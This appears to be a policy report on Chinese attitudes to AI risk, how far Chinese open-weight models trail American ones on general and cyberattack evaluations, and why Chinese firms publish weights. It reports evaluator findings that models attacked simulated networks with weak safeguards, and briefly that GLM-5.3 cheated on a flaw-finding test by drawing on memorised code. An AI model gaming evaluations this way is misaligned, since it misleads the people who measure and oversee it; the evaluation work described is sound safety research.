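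Some Chinese researchers had been less worried only months earlier. In late 2025 a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, which tests how well AI models can attack several connected machines, some of them behind real defences. The seven frontier models they tried could exploit some simple flaws, did much worse on the connected machines, and never got past defences such as web application firewalls, which screen the traffic reaching a website. The team concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

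That finding quickly became outdated. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

Chinese safety researchers have also taken up recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself, which is what American developers fear most. It was among the subjects at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai in summer 2026, where speakers included Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who advises the State Council. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further than most. He thinks a future superintelligence could threaten human survival, and wants the State Council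 to have legal power to suspend development of particular high-risk systems. He admits that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

The company founders use the term AGI freely. In January 2026 Z.ai, then still widely known as Zhipu, and Tsinghua held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, and Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, among the speakers. But Tse finds that people in China do not habitually attach a date to AGI or treat it as a finish line. In his account, Chinese entrepreneurs care more about technological self-sufficiency, useful products and profit.

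Tse wants to persuade Americans that China takes safety seriously, and he works with Chinese companies and government bodies, so he has some reason to play down any race. His claim about founders is an impression from inside the field, so it is weaker evidence than his claim about AI Plus, which anyone can check against the plan.

### The 2024 comparison of statements

Wasil and Durgin (2024) made an early attempt to compare the two countries in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They collected public statements about the most powerful forms of AI and the most extreme risks. For China, they searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then for related terms they found, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials, senior academics at leading universities and people likely to advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in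 Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they followed a similar procedure, concentrating on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

They found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid self-improvement) and systems escaping human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. In 2024, TC260 told companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and called these long-term risks. The main difference was that Chinese standards also covered political content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

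The study can't show how common these fears were. Wasil and Durgin deliberately looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they would have found agreement between the two countries even if most experts in both had thought such risks absurd. They describe their method as subjective and not comprehensive, and they had no access to private discussions.

They weren't looking for timelines either, though their examples are weak evidence of the same difference Tse describes. Bengio, a Canadian whom they include because he testified to the US Senate, said loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years", while none of the Chinese statements they quote gives a date. With so few quotations, that could easily be chance. The study also dates from a time when most Chinese models lagged well behind American ones and the best matched GPT-4 only under certain conditions. It is therefore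 better evidence of how long Chinese experts have discussed these risks than of what they think now.

### Why Chinese sources give fewer dates

One explanation is that many Chinese experts really do expect AGI later. CAICT's ranking and Huang Tiejun's estimate of around 2045 are direct evidence of this. There are also technical reasons to expect a later date. Tse says that most Chinese companies are scaling up large models much as American ones do, but that some prominent scientists and policy documents favour "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Robots gather experience more slowly than models that read text, so someone who thinks AGI depends on embodied AI would probably expect it to take longer.

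Others doubt that a single breakthrough will decide the AI competition. In a January 2026 speech, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described it as a marathon with a blurred finish line and said the country that spreads AI most efficiently will win (Ma, 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*). If Wu is right, the exact date of AGI matters much less than OpenAI thinks.

But this explanation works only for AGI and loss of control. On cyberattacks, Chen says the capability already exists, and Yao and Zhang signed a statement predicting that small groups would acquire it within a year. These warnings are about as urgent as any from the Five Eyes agencies. American experts' forecasts for AGI also differ by decades, and Huang's date is slightly earlier than the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Chinese officials seem relaxed mostly in comparison with a few American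 companies.

A second possible cause is the shortage of advanced chips, which gives Chinese companies less reason to promise AGI soon and the Chinese government more reason to define success as adoption. Tencent's Hy3 preview, released in April 2026, had 295 billion parameters, or weights, which made it relatively small, according to OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm*. The chip shortage may be one reason for its size, but a company may also prefer a model that costs less to run.

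A lack of chips in China would delay only Chinese AGI. An official in Beijing who believed OpenAI's and Anthropic's forecasts would still have good reason to be alarmed, whether or not Chinese companies could keep up. In 2025, China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration allowed their sale. The host of The Cognitive Revolution takes this as a sign that China isn't putting the race to AGI above everything else. It is only moderate evidence, because the H20 wasn't Nvidia's best chip and refusing it may have helped Chinese chipmakers, but it suggests that Beijing valued self-sufficiency more than getting compute as fast as possible.

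China's position as a follower explains more. A company that trails the leaders usually encounters dangerous capabilities after they do, and can learn from their experience before it needs a policy. Hy3 preview matched the best Chinese models but lagged those of OpenAI and Google. The timing of Chinese warnings fits this explanation. OpenAI began treating a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks in February 2026, Concordia AI's indices jumped by August, and Yao Shunyu gave his warning in November, just after Tencent released a stronger model. Webster's Chinese sources also expected the Americans to face loss of control first.

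If this is the main cause, Chinese developers should sound more like American ones as their models catch up, first on hacking, then on biology and last on loss of control. So far they have. Being behind gives Chinese companies a reason to wait, but Chinese scientists can still forecast danger by watching American developers, as Yao and Zhang were presumably doing in April.

The last explanation is that people in China can't say what they think. Political pressure does affect officials and executives, and Xi's wording matters. The CAC's warning and Chen's article both came within about two months of his July speech. Officials may have been waiting for permission, or they may all have been reacting to Mythos and Astra; the timing fits both. Tse explains that local officials, companies and investors take their priorities from top leaders' statements. A founder who reads AI Plus therefore has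 little to gain from announcing a date for AGI, even if nobody has forbidden it.

There is good evidence that censors have not imposed a general ban on discussing dangerous AI. At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, Xue Lan discussed how far away AGI was with ByteDance's head of research and another leading scientist. Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* Zhou Hui has written about threats to human survival in an academic journal. The CAC has even published a commentary on its website in which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory says that a government framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival, as China Daily reported. It would be odd for censors to allow all this and object only to predictions of when dangerous systems will arrive.

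Free discussion among experts doesn't necessarily change policy, however. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* takes the view that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on Chinese policymaking. People can also shade what they say for reasons other than fear of punishment. Dong (2025), a Tsinghua researcher, argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* that countries and companies everywhere promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. A government that wants the public to trust and use AI has some reason to avoid predicting disaster by 2028.

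Chinese officials and developers probably talk about AGI and loss of control differently from Americans mainly because they hold different beliefs. What Chinese companies say about hacking and biology is probably best explained by their being behind American companies, and chip shortages matter mainly because they keep China behind. Limits on speech make it hard to know what officials privately expect, so their silence shouldn't count as evidence that they think the danger is distant.

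### The two countries by capability

The two sides are closest on cyberattack and furthest apart on AI that improves itself.

| Capability | Chinese statements | American statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Already available to some countries and organisations (Chen, September 2026); some state-level capability for small groups by about April 2027 (Yao and Zhang, with Western scientists) | Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level (September 2026); transformation in "months" (Five Eyes agencies, June 2026) |
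| Biological and chemical weapons | Harmful biological capability "soon" (Yao Shunyu, November 2026); warning without a date (CAC, 2026) | Models can already help well-resourced attackers, but haven't crossed the threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, June and November 2026) |
| Loss of control | Unlikely in the near term (CAICT, November 2025); warning without a date (Xi, July 2026) | No agreed date; developers fear it chiefly from AI that improves itself |
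| AI that does AI research | A subject of discussion among safety researchers, without an official date | Automated researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI's target); roughly 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that builds its successor alone (Jack Clark of Anthropic) |
| AGI | Around 2045 (Huang Tiejun); absent from the AI Plus plan | 2050 (median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if AGI arrives before 2100) |

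## How far behind are Chinese open-weight models?

Chinese open-weight models trail the best American closed models by roughly four to seven months on most recent measures. The gap looks wider on the hardest hacking tasks and on tests whose questions aren't public. Once a closed model becomes dangerous, the lag is roughly how long it will take before anyone can download an equally capable one.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools without the same safeguards.

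### General ability

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new open model and finding how long ago a closed American model first performed as well. Open models may take more or less time than that to match today's best American models.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

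"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The choice of standard matters for models like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), and the uncertainty around Kimi's score was larger than either difference.

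Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the open-model lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models haven't been catching up on this index. Epoch separately found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The open-model lag is shorter probably because Meta's Llama models, which were American, were among the best open-weight models in the earlier years.

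The American government's evaluators at CAISI got a similar result for one model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup. It then combined results from many tests using a method from exam design that places each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale. A 400-point lead on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds about 91% of the time.

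GLM-5.2 looks closer to the frontier on other tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it only 3.4 months behind the frontier on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on that index, so the 3.4-month figure does not predict when open models would catch up with Fable 5.

### Cyberattack

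AISI ran two kinds of cyber test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks ranged from novice level to work that needs over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each one. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months before it.

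The second was a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. In the one AISI describes most fully, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore understates how far behind V4-Pro was on this test. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, since it has fewer networks than short tasks.

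Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, which is based on Anthropic's Mythos 5. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much less favorable results from the British and American institutes' tests of K3's hacking skills. The claim and the test results could both be right, since Moonshot was mainly advertising K3 as a coding model.

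K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine and gives credit for each stage of an attack. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Astra later scored 100%. At the most serious stage, the attacker can run any code they like. K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

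K3 still trailed April's closed models on this test. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%. GLM-5.2's score changed by about three points between the two CAISI reports, so the gap between K3 and GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but the gap between K3 and Mythos Preview is too large for a shift of that size to explain.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
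| GLM-5.2, general ability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, general ability on the Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber ability (CAISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network attack (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025, cyber ability (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |

The evaluators also found that the Chinese models' safeguards did little to prevent this work. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an attack as a technical exercise. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than the American ones. These results are for the models as supplied, before any changes by users.

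### From closed model to download: a worked example

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months AISI estimates, one that matches Mythos Preview would be available to download between August and November 2026.

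Kimi K3 arrived slightly earlier than expected. In July, it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its developer, Moonshot, planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that the company later released them under a custom licence.

But K3 finished the attack in only one of its ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models finished it in six and seven of theirs. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. A first completion is a convenient milestone because it has a date, but it treats a model that succeeds occasionally the same as one that succeeds most of the time. That difference may matter little to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it will matter a great deal to one who will be locked out after the first failed attempt.

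GLM-5.3 followed in August. Irregular, an AI security firm, tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a similar but not identical assessment, Astra completed nine of ten. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports two estimates that place GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, estimated that it was about four months behind. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

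Anthropic has a commercial interest in making Chinese models look dangerous, but it also gains from showing that its own product is far better, which this result does not show.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, after removing some hacking material from its training. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without that precaution. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33, according to Colville, who writes ASPI's newsletter on Chinese AI. He also reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cyber score of any open-weight model, and that it refused none of the questions. Moonshot says Mythos 5 scored only three percentage points higher on one important cyber test. Mythos 5 came out in June, so on that test a downloadable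 model came close to it within about five months.

So the forecast looks roughly right for models that can do much of what April's closed models did. It is less clear whether any open-weight model now fully matches Mythos Preview. The results for GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro come from different tests, and a good score for finding flaws doesn't show that a model can sustain a 32-step attack. AISI had also warned against this kind of extrapolation. It measured the lag by comparing open models with closed ones released up to February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Epoch AI also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in building attacks from known flaws, the area where K3 was weakest.

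The simulation is also easier than most real attacks because no one defends The Last Ones, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its designers deliberately included a route through it. AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one success that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks how dangerous models are rather than how far behind they are. It covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and its first report was for the third quarter of 2025. It was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, which it divides into cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. For each category, Concordia calculates a risk index from tests of what a model can do and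 how safely it behaves.

An index built this way can rise because models become more capable or behave less safely. For the misuse risks, greater capability is the more likely cause of the jump that Concordia reported in August 2026, because safeguards against misuse had been improving in May.

The index is harder to interpret for open-weight models. Good behavior in a test lowers a model's score, but that behavior is much less reassuring once the weights are public. Two models with the same score can therefore pose different risks if only one is downloadable.

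### Is the true gap larger or smaller?

Published scores probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing software, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unusual tests can also show longer lags. In *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch's findings, open models trail by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

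Even a model that was not deliberately tuned for a test may have seen the answers in training. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this is more a reason to distrust the test than to think the gap is much larger.

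Computing power is another reason to expect a larger gap, at least in future. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about 10 trillion trillion arithmetic operations (FLOP) and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many for GPT-5 eight months earlier, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek evidently uses its chips efficiently, but if the next big improvements need much more computing power, Chinese developers will have trouble following quickly.

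American companies don't always release their best models, so the American frontier is further ahead than Epoch can measure. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights only 11 days after launching it. The time between releases is still the more useful measure for defenders, because most of them can't use unreleased models.

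The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because evaluators mostly test open models as published, and anyone with the weights can train them further for a particular job. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A little extra training can be cheap, but it won't reproduce everything the leading companies do after a model's initial training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this later work will use 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

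Lower prices narrow the gap for anyone on a budget. At advertised rates, a full-length attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The official comparisons also use American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure everything the models can do. Ordinary customers get versions that block much of this work, so an attacker choosing between a restricted American model and an unrestricted Chinese one may already find the Chinese one more useful.

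The gap has disappeared on some practical tasks. A Security, an Israeli firm, built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so the models couldn't have memorised them, and tested seven models using its own attack software. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once across its three runs. The test didn't include any Anthropic models, and the results depended partly on A Security's software.

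The general gap is probably somewhat larger than Epoch's estimate of four months. The gap in what an attacker can use in practice is probably smaller than the ExploitBench scores suggest, at least against poorly defended targets.

### The lead and the race

Qian argues that American fears of losing to China have little to do with these measurements. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could comfortably slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

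She thinks people rely on evidence about other things where direct evidence is missing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025, although people point to prominent researchers who have returned to China.

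The measurements support Qian's view of the race. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and if tuning to public tests inflates Chinese models' scores, the American lead is larger than it appears. But her argument is much less reassuring about open weights. Even if the United States stayed six months ahead indefinitely, every dangerous capability that American companies released would be available to download about six months later.

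If the same lag of four to seven months applies to Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" in September 2026, a downloadable model would match it between January and April 2027. January looks too early because GLM-5.3 was far behind Astra in Irregular's tests. A Chinese developer might also decide not to publish such a model, but Moonshot's stated policy would allow it. The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model that only equalled Astra wouldn't extend it.

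## Why do Chinese developers release their weights, and does Beijing want them to?

Chinese developers publish their weights mainly because it is good for business. Publishing gets a little-known company noticed and wins customers who wouldn't trust a Chinese online service. Beijing likes the results and has let the releases continue. But it hasn't promised that companies may publish whatever they build, and in October 2026 it proposed new export controls on AI.

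### What the companies gain

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, because they saw that a company could become famous by publishing its weights and still earn money from its API. Publishing the weights also helped with American distrust of Chinese companies. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li as saying that in the American market "people just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without sending data to its developer.

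Webster thinks the attention also helps start-ups find investors and staff. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, sounded more idealistic in 2024, when he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned respect. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes both him and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who was blunter. In March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi models were still closed, Yang said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, though laggards might do it to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and he described the decision as part belief and part strategy. He said that publishing didn't improve the model but could help Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up building a legal assistant on top of K2.

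Yang's two statements are consistent if Moonshot published because it was behind. If so, a Chinese company that took the lead would have a good reason to stop publishing.

Many outsiders think Chinese developers release their weights because they are short of computing power. When users run a model on other machines, its developer can keep more of its own chips for training. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that this shortage explains much. They point out that Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and has published more models than anyone, and that Meta published its models without facing export controls. They also argue that older chips can handle ordinary requests and that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity.

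The comparison with Alibaba is weaker now that the company has withheld some of its best models. ByteDance, another giant, keeps its Doubao models closed, while the start-ups publish their main ones. A shortage would produce roughly this pattern, but so would large companies having more existing customers to charge. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, calls the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". It probably reduces the revenue start-ups lose by publishing, since they couldn't have served every paying user anyway, but it probably isn't their main reason to publish.

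Free models also put pressure on American prices. A study cited by Kotasthane and colleagues found that Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. But American companies can still charge a premium for their best models. A start-up also seems unlikely to give away its main product just to hurt OpenAI, since all of OpenAI's other competitors would share the benefit.

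Alibaba has a clearer reason because it sells the computing that people need to run the models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects open source to increase demand for that computing, and says companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the quarter to September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues give much of the credit to developers who build on Qwen, but the growth figure alone can't show how much those developers contributed.

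Publishing also speeds up research across the industry. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares Chinese developers to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's releases. But a company can use its rivals' published work without publishing anything itself. Shared research therefore explains China's overall progress better than it explains any one company's decision to publish, unless that company's researchers push for openness.

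### The companies that keep models closed

Researchers at Moonshot apparently push for releasing the weights. Technicians there said in May 2026 that the research team favoured publishing because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist. Chinese media had reported a similar dispute at Alibaba in January, between a technical team that wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about API sales. These disputes suggest that the government was not ordering either company to publish.

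Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. It sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API and kept Qwen 3.7 closed, then said on 19 July, two days after Xi called for openness, that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8. The Strategist says Xi's speech was the likely reason. Alibaba later released another Qwen model without its weights, so political pressure to publish seems fairly weak. At the conference where Xi spoke, the chair's statement from a high-level meeting praised open source but also told governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices".

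On 3 December even DeepSeek published a policy that lets it withhold weights it considers too risky. In the summer, according to AiF's Russian report *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, Liang had told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle, even for his strongest models, and that he couldn't see what ByteDance gained by keeping its model closed. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) stresses that the company still says it is committed to open weights, on the grounds that they speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how models behave.

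### What Xi said in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He was presenting four views on how AI should develop internationally. The first called for openness and common benefit, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability".

Readers disagree about how to combine the two views. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* says Xi encouraged open source without conditions. Webster thinks this reading ignores the second view, which is part of a long-standing formula. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving both equal weight. According to Webster, the government knows that development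 and security can conflict and insists on having both.

Webster is right that Xi didn't attach a condition to the sentence on open source, but an official who read the whole speech would find support for either approving or blocking a release. The formula is too general for a ministry to use in judging whether a particular model is too dangerous. Other bodies were a little more specific that month. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and China's standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

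The releases Beijing has permitted are stronger evidence of its position. The government could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, so Webster infers that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights ten days after the speech.

Beijing has allowed these releases, but that doesn't mean it planned them. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the government decided to encourage more releases after seeing the worldwide response. Meinhardt and colleagues judged in December 2025 that official support had contributed substantially to the growth of open models, but that it wasn't the only cause and might not last.

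Cheung and Wang describe two domestic benefits of open weights for Beijing. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model once they have its weights, which makes it easier for China to do without Nvidia. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can also run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. But developers could give these users the weights privately, so the second benefit gives Beijing a good reason to want strong Chinese models but little reason to let the rest of the world download them.

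### Open models as foreign policy

The diplomatic benefits depend on publishing the weights. On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to help developing countries close an "intelligence gap". Xi also pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from those countries.

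Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which China offered finance to developing countries before Washington proposed an alternative. But countries could already download Chinese models before WAICO existed, without the complicated negotiations needed for a loan to build a railway or a power station. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen.

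Anyone can download a model without joining WAICO, so membership has to offer something else, such as training, technical help or a say in common rules. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, hopes that the models will spread the rules too. He argues that countries that use them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

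Published weights give Beijing less control over foreign users than an API would, because a government that has downloaded Qwen can retrain it, run it on its own machines and ignore Chinese standards. Beijing could still reserve future models or technical support for friendly countries, and Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing might give WAICO's members better access. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, doubts WAICO will gain much traction, because China has already set up and abandoned several international platforms.

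Chinese models have spread widely, whatever happens to WAICO. About 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face, which people make by adapting existing models, now start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Beijing therefore has a strong diplomatic reason to keep good models available, though not necessarily the best ones.

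### The Chinese debate over limits

Chinese specialists were worried about open weights well before Xi's speech. In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identified growing concern in a new Chinese standards roadmap about the abuse of open-source models. On 30 September 2026, Concordia AI asked in *AI Safety in China* whether it was safe to release the country's best models with open weights, and analysed how China weighs the risks against the benefits.

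Several legal scholars favour "tiered governance", with stricter rules for more sensitive technologies. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a roundtable organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court.

| Technology | Chen's proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers may publish it after filing with the regulator |
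| Strategic and frontier | Developers must pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
| Core technology that bears on national security | In principle no publication, or only a limited release under strict control |

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the last condition would already rule out most of China's leading open-weight models, because they are good at finding software flaws. A workable rule would need to specify how much help a model must provide before its release is banned.

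Cheung and Wang write that Beijing is converging on tiered governance, which would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. Their evidence is weaker than that claim, and they acknowledge that the idea is still under discussion among legal scholars and in party media. There are signs of official interest. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea to the public, and the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to the Financial Times, the discussions included whether foreigners should still be able to download those models freely.

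A rule that let only Chinese users download a model would be hard to enforce, because any of them could send the file abroad. Gu Lingyun, who spoke at the same roundtable as Chen, worried that neither developers nor regulators can track weights once people have altered them and passed them on. Gu also described open weights as "digital infrastructure" that matters for China's sovereignty. The debate hasn't split into two camps, partly because the same person can hold both views.

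Some people in the industry think publishing the weights adds little danger. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to threaten China with these models, and that the United States, which has it, already has better models. This argument is fairly persuasive about hostile governments but less so about criminals, who don't need to threaten a whole country and can run a model like GLM-5.2 fairly cheaply.

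### What might close the models

Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. He doubts that fear of dissidents will settle the matter, because people in China face identity checks and surveillance when they go online and try to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change the government's mind, though evidently they haven't yet.

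Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium China, says only a major security incident could reverse Beijing's position on open releases. Beijing's handling of COVID-19 suggests to her that it would then close itself off rather than share what had happened. She thinks Chinese leaders take AI risk seriously but don't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

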